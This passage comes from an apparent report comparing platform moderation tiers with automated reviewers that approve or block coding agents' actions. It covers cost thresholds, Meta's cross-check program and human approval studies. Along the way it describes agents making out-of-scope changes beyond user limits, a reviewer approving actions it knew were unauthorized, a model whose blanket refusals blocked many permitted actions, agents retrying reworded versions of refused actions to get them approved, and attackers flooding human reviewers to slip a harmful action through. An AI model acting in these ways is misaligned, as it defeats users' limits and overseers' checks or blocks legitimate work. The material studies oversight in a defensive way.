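With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the number of actions Claude Code wrongly allowed fell from 10 of 24 to one. This was because the model refused every request for a second-pass judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

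More information didn't reduce misses by itself either. Nine models following a common review procedure had an average miss rate of 58% with the original requests, 62% when the results of the agent's earlier commands were added, and 59% when facts such as who owned each object were added as well. A reviewer that knows a file belongs to a colleague still can't tell whether the agent may change it if the user never said to leave colleagues' files alone.

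Once the scope was clear, the same information helped a lot. Stating the scope cut the average miss rate to 9%, adding command results cut it to 2%, and adding facts about each object cut it to 1%. The effect was largest for cancelling jobs, where a command may contain only an identification number. The miss rate there fell from 60% with the scope stated to 4% when the reviewer could also read the earlier results.

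This complicates Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its reviewer, because the reviewer can't apply some clear rules without them. Yang and colleagues' results show the benefit of the extra information but not the danger, since they didn't put planted text in the reviewer's input.

#### Ignoring a lack of consent

Codex's remaining misses had a different cause from the one Anthropic found. Its reviewer rates both the user's authorization and the risk. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorization rating, so it had detected that the user hadn't consented. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of the 16 approvals, its stated reasons included that the action was small, limited or reversible.

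Whether these approvals count as errors depends partly on policy. OpenAI's rules require strong authorization mainly for high-risk actions, so the reviewer may have been following them. Yang and colleagues count the approvals as errors because the agent crossed a limit the user had set. A user who wrote that limit into the request would probably also consider them errors.

#### What a clear request changes

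When the agents themselves received the scope statements and repeated all 128 tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's had ended with out-of-scope changes. Clear instructions therefore prevented more harm than any change to the reviewer, because the agents stopped attempting out-of-scope actions.

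The researchers derived the statements from the benchmark's answers, so each one contained exactly the restrictions that mattered. Real users won't usually give such complete instructions, and they may not know which restrictions will matter until the agent finds a colleague's files. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents should ask when the scope is uncertain, but they didn't measure how often this would interrupt people.

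Developers can at least write their own rules more precisely. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested small, fast models that return a probability for each rule without writing text. With one-sentence rules, one of these models, Jev 1.14, caught 89.3% of the violations in a set of synthetic actions but also interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised the share of violations caught to 98.2% and cut the share of harmless actions interrupted to 4.8%.

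Beno works for a company that sells this kind of review, and language models wrote both the test cases and the labels. The labels also followed the fuller version of the rules, which gave that version an advantage. But the study also shows that an error rate can look small when it is reported per rule. With the short rules, Jev's false positive rate was only 2.5% per rule. Each action faced 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt it, so the false positive rate per action was 30.6%.

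### Harm that the command doesn't reveal

Even a precise rule is of little use if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes files that a project can rebuild. But a file in the project determines what it deletes, and that could include the source code. Anthropic's reviewer can examine a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script appears in the agent's tool calls, but it doesn't receive the contents of scripts that existed before the session.

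In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. They ran Claude Code's auto mode with another company's models as agent and reviewer, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's reviewer model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins.

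The researchers then replaced the built-in reviewer with a system called Caper, keeping the same models. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. The reviewer reads this record before deciding, and if it refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and wrongful blocks fell to 2.0% of the twins.

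In a separate version of the test, a model reviewer that read the files involved and predicted the command's effects allowed harm in 3.9% of dangerous tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. Observing the real effects reduced wrongful blocks to 1.0%, but harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks.

A trial run is safe only when its effects stay inside the copy, so Caper cuts off the network. The trial can reveal that a cleanup script would erase a folder, but if the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the record contains only an attempted connection. The reviewer must still judge that deletion from the command and the conversation.

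## Thresholds and escalation tiers

A reviewer has to decide what to do with a post or a command even when it isn't sure whether the item is harmful. Platforms usually sort items into three bands by harm score. Software acts alone on the highest band, people review the middle one, and the rest stays up. The human queue is an escalation tier, a more careful and more expensive level of review that receives only what the level below passes up.

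The middle band has to be very narrow. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. By early 2025, Meta had also started automating the bottom of the band, using language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules.

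### Where to set a threshold

The best threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let p be the chance that an item is harmful, C_block the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of a miss. Correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. Allowing the item has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

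(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

This is a simple case of the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

If leaving up a rule-breaking post does five times as much harm as removing a permitted one, the platform should remove a post when the chance of a violation is above 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. Now suppose an agent tries to delete a database, where a wrongful block forces one retry and a wrongful deletion is as bad as 1,000 retries. The threshold for blocking is then 1/(1 + 1,000), or about 0.1%. A reviewer that is 99% sure the deletion is harmless should still block it, because the remaining 1% is about ten times the threshold.

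These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. If losing the database were only 100 times as bad as a retry, the threshold would still be about 1%.

### Adding a person

A third option is to ask a person, which incurs a loss h that includes the delay and the interruption. We assume for now that the person always decides correctly, although real reviewers don't. Asking then has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above h / C_miss, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − h / C_block.

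When h is 0.2, the platform should leave the post up if p is below 4%, ask a person to review it if p is between 4% and 80%, and remove it if p is above 80%. These are the three bands of the standard design, and they follow from the costs.

In TSPA's example, software removes posts that score above 0.99 and people review those between 0.8 and 0.99. Running the same formulas backwards shows how bad each mistake would have to be to justify those thresholds. If the scores were true probabilities, the upper threshold would imply that a wrongful removal is worth 100 human reviews to avoid, and the lower threshold would imply that leaving up hate speech is worth only 1.25. A wrongful removal would then be 80 times as bad as leaving up hate speech, which few platforms would say they believe. TSPA's numbers are only an illustration, but a real platform could easily end up with similar ones because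 staff time limits how many posts it can send for review.

For the database deletion, suppose that interrupting the user is as bad as five retries. Asking would then beat blocking only if p were below 1 − 5/1, which is negative, so asking is never the best choice. The same is true whenever an interruption is worse than a wrongful block.

If the agent can finish the task another way, however, a block only makes it retry. The agent will have to ask anyway when there is no safer path, such as when the user really did want the database deleted. It therefore makes sense to block first and ask only if the agent gets stuck. In the illustrative count from Trębacz and colleagues, three of seven refusals ended with a question to the user. At that rate, blocking first leads to one retry plus three-sevenths of an interruption on average. This is better than asking straight away as long as a retry is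 less than four-sevenths as disruptive as an interruption, which it usually will be because a retry takes up no human attention.

### Ordering the queue

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported. Meta says much of it was mild or clearly within the rules. The company later began ranking its human review queue by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation.

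Ranking by reach makes sense under the formulas above. If ten times as many people will see a post, both kinds of error cost roughly ten times as much, but a review costs the same. In the earlier example, the error costs become 10 and 50, and the band in which a person should decide widens from 4–80% to 0.4–98%. Ryan Barnes, a Facebook product manager, similarly said in VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* that the company expected to automate more where a violation was less severe and wasn't going viral.

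Fixed thresholds work badly when the workload changes. On a busy day, the queue overflows and harmful posts collect views while they wait. On a quiet day, reviewers have time to correct the software's mistakes but never receive them. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to a person only when the expected loss from letting software decide exceeds the expected loss from delaying the other posts in the queue. In their simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

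They also point out that the software learns only from posts that people review, so it may never learn about its mistakes outside the middle band. Their algorithm reserves one place in the queue for a post whose label would be especially informative, even if the post itself doesn't matter much.

Queue order matters more when one team supervises many agents, or when a developer pays people to check approvals afterwards, than it does for a single user's agent waiting for an answer. Those people should start with the actions that could do the most damage, and keep some time for actions that the automated reviewer classified as routine.

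### Cross-check

Since 2013, Meta has run a program, now called cross-check, that gives some posts extra human review before they can be removed. An ordinary user's post usually comes down as soon as software or a moderator decides it breaks the rules, but a post from an account on one of Meta's lists stays up while more people review it. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports that the lists held about 660,000 users and other entities in October 2021, including politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add someone to a list.

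Giving prominent users' posts extra review before removal is reasonable, since wrongly removing a post by someone with millions of followers affects many people. But the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found serious problems with how the program worked.

#### Delays

A post from a listed account could go through up to five reviews. Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so removing one that late prevents little of the harm.

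In the best-known case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views, according to press reports that the Oversight Board cites. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It removed the content but did not disable the account, even though disabling it was the normal penalty.

The extra reviews could also correct only wrongful removals, because any reviewer who thought the post was acceptable ended the process, while removal required every reviewer to agree. If each of four extra reviewers wrongly cleared 10% of violating posts, and their errors were independent, about 34% of violating posts would stay up. Meta has another system that takes a majority vote, with more reviewers for posts that are spreading widely or could do serious harm. A majority vote can correct mistakes of either kind, and three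 reviewers who each err 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority in only about 3% of cases, again if their errors are independent.

#### Unequal treatment

Posts from listed users were guaranteed to reach staff who could apply all of Meta's exceptions and consider context. Only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had marked for action reached such staff through cross-check. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but produced 42% of the content reviewed through the lists. Meta had a team to enrol government officials and a spending criterion for businesses, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders who needed protection.

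Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of initial decisions that the extra review reversed. For listed accounts, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. But a lenient reviewer will overturn more decisions than a careful one, and Meta gave the Oversight Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

#### Selection by content

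In 2021 Meta added a second route, open to any user. Software selects posts for extra review based on how sensitive the topic and account are, how many people are likely to see the post, how severe the penalty is, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong. Reviewers overturned 70–80% of the first decisions on these posts, so the software was evidently good at finding mistakes.

However, the reviewers of these posts had to handle posts from the listed accounts first. If they didn't reach a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original decision, so it was probably removing many permitted posts even though its own software had flagged the decisions as likely mistakes. Another Meta queue rechecks suspected mistakes after removal, but the Oversight Board notes that it also depends on spare capacity.

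The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove severe content during the extra review, separate its business interests from its human rights aims, and publicly mark some protected accounts. Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe content while reviews were pending and audited most of its lists every year. It refused to mark accounts, arguing that this would make them targets.

### A weaker penalty for a less certain decision

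Platforms can also match the penalty to how sure they are that a violation occurred. In 2020, YouTube did not issue strikes for content removed without human review unless it was very confident that the content broke its rules. Strikes add up and can eventually lead YouTube to remove a channel, so a wrongful strike does more damage than a wrongful removal.

The threshold formula supports deciding removals and strikes separately. Suppose a wrongful removal still does 1 unit of harm and leaving up a violation does 5, while a wrongful strike does 20 and failing to give a deserved one does 5. The platform should then remove a video when the chance of a violation is above 17%, but add a strike only when it is above 80%. Between those thresholds, it should remove the video without adding a strike.

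The drawback is that some people who deliberately break the rules go unpunished. YouTube accepted this during an emergency, probably rightly, since it granted half of the appeals it decided that spring.

An action reviewer can use a similar range of responses. Blocking one command is mild and needs little evidence. Ending the session or withdrawing the agent's access to a server can waste hours of work, so the reviewer should require much stronger evidence, such as a series of blocked commands.

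### The two passes in Claude Code

The two passes of Claude Code's reviewer are automated escalation tiers. The first pass is instructed to err on the side of blocking, which amounts to a low threshold expressed in words.

The main benefit of using two passes is that the system can be cautious without being slow or constantly interrupting work. In Anthropic's tests, only about one action in 12 needed the second pass, and the model can reuse most of its processing of the conversation from the first pass.

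As in cross-check, the second pass reviews only what the first has blocked, so it can turn a block into an approval but never the reverse. It can therefore only reduce wrongful blocks and increase misses, and it did both in Anthropic's tests.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the action. At the error rates in those tests, if one in 1,000 actions is harmful, the second pass prevents about 8,100 wrongful blocks for every 100,000 actions and lets through about ten more harmful ones. It therefore reduces total harm only if one missed harmful action does less harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. If one in 100 actions is harmful, that number falls to about 77.

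Most shell commands are probably well below either limit. The database deletion, at 1,000 retries, is above both, so the first pass alone would do better. These limits are rough because the miss rates come from only 52 cases, but they suggest that the reasoning pass shouldn't be able to clear every kind of action. For a few actions that are very hard to undo, a block on the first pass could go straight to the user.

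A higher tier is also more useful if it has better information than the one below. The second pass involves more reasoning, but it uses the same conversation, so it can't reveal that a server belongs to a colleague. Meta made a similar mistake with cross-check, where, according to the Oversight Board, the team that could apply exceptions often didn't know the local language and relied on translations and notes from the tier below. For agents, the next tier could look up who owns the server, or run the command in an isolated copy, as Wu and colleagues' system does.

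### Refusal limits

Giving the agent a reason for a refusal helps it find a safer approach, but may also help it find a version of the same action that the reviewer will approve. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game Codex's reviewer and stop the agent after repeated refusals, partly to make such attempts less likely.

Retries give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three versions of a harmful action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. After 20 attempts, the chance is about 98%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer that blocks the first version for the right reason will probably block the next. Still, a reviewer that works well on single actions can fail against a persistent agent unless something limits the number of attempts.

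Like Claude Code, Codex has a limit of three refusals in a row. Claude Code's other limit is a total of 20 refusals in a session, whereas Codex stops the agent after ten refusals in the last 50 reviews within the same turn (the agent's work on one request).

Three blocks in a row are a strong signal. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks three given harmless actions in a row is about 1 in 16 million. In practice, a harmless session is more likely to reach the limit because the reviewer has misunderstood the request and keeps repeating the same mistake. Stopping to ask the user is the right response in that case too.

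Any approval resets Codex's count of consecutive refusals, so the other limits are needed to catch an agent that mixes refused actions with acceptable ones. In a long session, wrongful blocks alone could reach Claude Code's total of 20. At a wrongful block rate of 0.4%, that would take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. Codex's limit depends on the recent rate of refusals, so it doesn't penalise a long session. But an agent that had one in every six actions refused could continue indefinitely in Codex, while Claude Code would stop it after about 120 reviewed actions. A developer could reasonably use both kinds of limit.

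### When no person is present

If nobody is available to answer, the top tier can't be used and the reviewer can only allow or block. Ending the process at the refusal limit, as Claude Code does, is safer than letting the agent continue, but stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had never started or had finished.

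Where possible, the system should save the agent's work and ask the user about the refused action later. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If a task is dangerous to interrupt, the developer should set its permissions before it starts.

An unanswered request for authorization shouldn't count as approval. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) sets out a framework for agents that choose between staying silent, asking and acting. It rules out external actions when authorization is unknown but still lets the agent ask for it. Cross-check had the opposite default for listed accounts, leaving their posts visible until somebody made a final decision. That default was questionable for posts and would be much worse for commands that can't be reversed.

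### Which rules carry over

#### Reversibility and reach

Tiering by the size of the possible harm also works well for agents, because it reflects how bad it is to miss a harmful action compared with blocking a harmless one. For agents, reach means the number of people or systems an action could affect. Reversibility deserves more weight than it gets on platforms, because a missed action that can't be undone can do a thousand times as much harm as one that can.

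Developers still have to be selective about which actions they send to people for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including sending emails and making purchases. Under that rule, an agent that sends 50 routine emails a day would produce 50 prompts, and the user would soon approve them out of habit. An automated reviewer could handle messages to known colleagues and ask the user about those that go to strangers or carry attachments.

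*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions should go without human review. In its model, unreviewed errors feed into later actions, so harm rises faster than the number of unreviewed actions. In one example, where the average harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, people should review about a fifth of actions. But the model treats all actions alike, and a developer would get much more from reviewing the riskiest fifth than a random fifth.

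#### The actor's status

Cross-check shows what can go wrong when status decides who gets careful review. Some differences in status are legitimate for agents, since a database administrator has permissions that an intern doesn't. But those permissions should cover specific systems and operations. A general reputation for trustworthiness, whether the user's or the agent's, is a poor reason to skip review.

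An agent's good record may come mostly from easy tasks. It also offers no protection if the agent reads a web page with planted instructions, because the attacker then benefits from the trust the agent has earned. The Oversight Board raised a similar concern about hackers taking over protected accounts.

If a developer uses lists of trusted users, agents or commands, the Board's recommendations are a good starting point. The lists should have written criteria, at least two people should approve each addition, and somebody should review every entry at least once a year. Developers should also measure errors separately for listed actors. The Board found no sign that Meta was doing this. No status should exempt an actor from the checks on the most severe actions.

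#### The model's stated confidence

A 0.1% threshold is useful only if the reviewer's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 1,000 of the actions it scores at 0.1% turns out to be harmful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) lists misstated confidence among the common failings of language models. A model that estimates the risk at 0.1% when it is really 1% would allow the database deletion at ten times the acceptable risk.

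Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data. Even if people examined 3,000 actions scored at 0.1% and found none harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Each type of action would also need its own check, because a model may be well calibrated on file edits but overconfident about permissions.

Until a developer has that evidence, it should send an action to a higher tier when the reviewer's stated confidence is low, but it shouldn't let an action skip a tier because that confidence is high. Fixed facts, such as whether a web domain is on the approved list in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, are a safer basis for skipping review.

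#### Limits on trading costs

Under the threshold formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm. That is a reasonable way to weigh uncertain risks, but a poor way to treat a limit the user has set. If the user has told the agent not to touch a colleague's files, the reviewer shouldn't approve a change to them because it is small and would save time. *Proactive Service Agents* likewise argues that a large benefit can't make up for a lack of authorization. This matters in practice because Codex's reviewer approved poorly authorized actions in Yang and colleagues' tests. A reviewer should first check whether the action is within the user's limits, and weigh harms against benefits only if it is.

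## Human reviewers as the standard and as the last resort

Sending a hard case to a person helps only if the person judges it better than the software would. How much a company loses by removing people altogether also depends on how much better they judge. Human moderators make many mistakes but seem to get most decisions right. Users who approve an agent's commands one at a time appear to do far worse.

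### How often moderators are wrong

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note, included in a file from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020), that Facebook's review teams made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. He attributed most of the mistakes to nuances in the rules, such as the distinction between a gun for sale and a paintball gun.

Outsiders rarely have agreed right answers to check decisions against, so they measure how often reviewers agree with each other. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) cites two studies in which moderators judged comments from large Reddit communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of the comments in one study and 13% in the other. If each comment has a right yes-or-no answer, one moderator must be wrong whenever a pair disagrees. A 23% disagreement rate therefore implies that the average moderator was wrong at least 11.5% of the time, and more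 if both sometimes made the same mistake.

Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two people who guessed would still agree on many posts. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement, and P_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often the reviewers use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the first Reddit study, P_o was 77% and kappa was 0.46, so P_e was about 57%. The moderators' rate of agreement was a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

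Written rules help reviewers agree somewhat more. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judging Arabic posts reached a kappa of 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they relied on personal opinion. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral.

The hate speech study also shows why raw agreement is a bad measure when violations are rare. Its annotators agreed on whether a post was a scam over 97% of the time, yet their average kappa was only 0.25. If two reviewers each call 2% of posts scams, they would agree on about 96% of posts by chance. The problem is probably worse for agent actions. If two people each flag one action in 200, they would agree 99% of the time by chance, so a developer's report of 99% agreement among its labellers is little evidence that they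 judge violations consistently.

### Twenty seconds per decision

Some of these errors come from how platforms organise the work. Moderators in India typically received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). They favoured cases they could settle quickly. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it.

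When Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people, it may therefore be comparing them with people who had very little time. That comparison is fair if the alternative is the same rushed review, but we can't infer from it how the models would compare with people who had five minutes per post.

The work also harms moderators. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and studied a smaller American sample that included a comparison group of data labellers and technology support workers. About 26% of moderators in each sample scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cutoff for depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators had much more severe trauma symptoms than the comparison group.

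Moderators in distress may be more likely to answer surveys about their mental health. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by surveying about 80% of the moderators at one company. They found moderate-to-severe psychological distress in 24% of those surveyed, and more distress among those who saw upsetting material daily.

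These figures are a good reason to automate some moderation even where software is no more accurate than people. The argument doesn't apply to reviewing agents' actions, because reading shell commands is tedious but hardly traumatic.

### The study of 1,053 testers

The most direct comparison between people and an action reviewer comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

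The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The rest of this table follows from these counts and their overlap, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either check flagged would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. Adding the person would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

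The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. The commands that were hard for the software were apparently hard for people too, which is a problem for a design that relies on a tired user to catch the automated reviewer's mistakes.

Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain all of the testers' decline, since those who approve everything without reading get through more prompts and may make up a larger share of the testers who saw the late commands.

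#### How far to trust it

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A programmer whose own database is at stake would presumably look harder. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, which would make 13.6% too high.

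The commands were plainly dangerous, the kind that software needs the least help to catch. Most of auto mode's known misses involve misjudging what the user had consented to. A user knows what they meant by "clean up the PR", but the tester in this study had no such knowledge to contribute.

Anthropic's account of the study also covers only missed commands, not wrongful blocks. A reviewer that refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Auto mode rarely blocked actions wrongly in Anthropic's earlier test, which makes this less of a worry, but that test used different actions.

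Those reservations together are not enough to explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. Even if real users caught four times as much as the testers did, they would still catch only a little over half.

Evidence from actual use points the same way but is weaker. Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

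### When people do better

Yan (2026) reported a much higher figure in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In one arm of the experiment, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, and on average they blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

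The task was easier in several ways than in Anthropic's study. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including any amount of money or recipient. The session was short, and participants should have refused well over a third of the actions. They could also tell the actions apart, as 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

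Some of their approvals probably weren't mistakes. If an assistant offers to add travel insurance for $12 and the user says yes, the user has authorized the purchase. The user can decide on the spot what they want, which an action reviewer can only estimate.

The two studies suggest that people judge better when they understand what they are approving, but many permission prompts don't give them enough information to do so. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Rereading a prompt such as "python3 setup.py" wouldn't help, because the effect depends on what the script contains.

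Users give mixed reports of how carefully they review permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on those requests would be a sensible way to ration attention, but Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands of a kind that should have stood out.

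A user's confidence is not much of a guide either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that made a visible check fail. When the checks passed despite a defect, participants often missed it and were still very confident.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission prompts, which fits this pattern. A plan appears once, in words, before the work starts, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. But users probably reject most plans because they want something done differently, and rarely because the plan is dangerous, so the 39% rate is evidence of engagement rather than skill at catching harm.

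### Why people miss rare targets

Even early in their sessions, the testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that they didn't expect to see a dangerous command.

Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where a person looks at a series of images and says whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

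People miss more targets when targets are rare, perhaps because they give up on each image sooner or demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, that attention drifts away from the task. The effect also appears in radiologists and airport screeners, and neither training nor forcing people to wait before answering has eliminated it.

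Reviewing permission prompts is similar to screening X-rays in that the reviewer is looking for something rare, and harmful commands in ordinary use are probably much rarer than 1%. The size of the effect may be quite different, though, because the user reads one command instead of searching a crowded picture.

#### Planting known cases

In the laboratory, adding extra targets has helped people find rare ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards, the students found more of the Ts in the regular displays without raising more false alarms. Airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags.

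The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When the students had two kinds of target to find, planting mostly one kind did little to help them find the other. If a developer tests its human reviewers only with obvious deletions of whole disks, they probably won't get better at noticing a subtle change in permissions.

#### Errors in the labels

The low-prevalence effect matters even to a developer that never asks users to approve anything, because human reviewers still have to label samples of allowed actions to estimate how many harmful ones got through. In the earlier recall example, reviewers found 30 violations in the sample, which gave a recall estimate of 75%. If they overlooked 30% of the violations, the sample contained about 43, and recall was about 68%.

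Pooling several opinions doesn't always fix this, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most people do and so helps only when most of them are right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that crowds, like individuals, miss more when targets are rare. In one condition where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining their answers raised the miss rate further.

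Expert labels show hints of the same bias. For *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), three researchers rechecked a sample of comments that professional raters had already judged. At most 2% of the comments flagged as violations looked harmless, but 8 of the 100 unflagged comments might have broken a rule. That is a small sample, and some of the eight were ambiguous without their context.

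Planting known harmful actions in the labellers' queue can make labellers more attentive and also correct the estimate of how many real harmful actions there are. If labellers catch 70 of 100 planted actions, the developer can divide the number of real ones they found by 0.7 to estimate the total.

### Attention as a limited budget

If people become less reliable with each extra decision, asking them to review more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this with a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 decisions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. In a set of 125 agent actions, sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of the actions let through 42% of the dangerous ones.

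An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by flooding it with harmless requests. Suppose the attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones and the system sends 88% of routine actions for review. By the time the malicious action arrives, the reviewer has made 44 decisions, 19 beyond its capacity, and has about a 40% chance of approving it. If the system sends only 26%, the reviewer has made 13 decisions and is still within its capacity.

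These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, which nobody has fitted to real people. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives rough support to the general idea of fatigue, but even at their freshest they caught about one dangerous command in six, while Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect. Cutting the number of prompts would therefore help real users less than it helps the simulated reviewer.

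Turan also reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.52 on whether the 125 actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked. The three "reviewers" were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict character, so much of the disagreement came from the instructions. The kappa is therefore not a measure of human agreement, though it is close to the figures for human moderators. The correct answers were Turan's own. How well people agree about risky agent actions is still largely unknown, and developers could find out with fairly little work by having several engineers label the same few hundred actions.

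### What people still contribute

People still matter because the user is often the only one who knows what the task was supposed to cover. In Yang and colleagues' tests, most of the out-of-scope actions broke restrictions that the action reviewer could not read.

People also supply the labels that developers use to check the software. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), for example, compared language models with human reviewers on videos that professional reviewers had labelled. Such a test counts any disagreement with the professionals as an error. If their labels were wrong 10% of the time, a model that was always right would score 90%, and one that copied all their mistakes would score 100%. Human labels therefore limit how much a developer can learn, but without them the developer could only check one model against another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*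 (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

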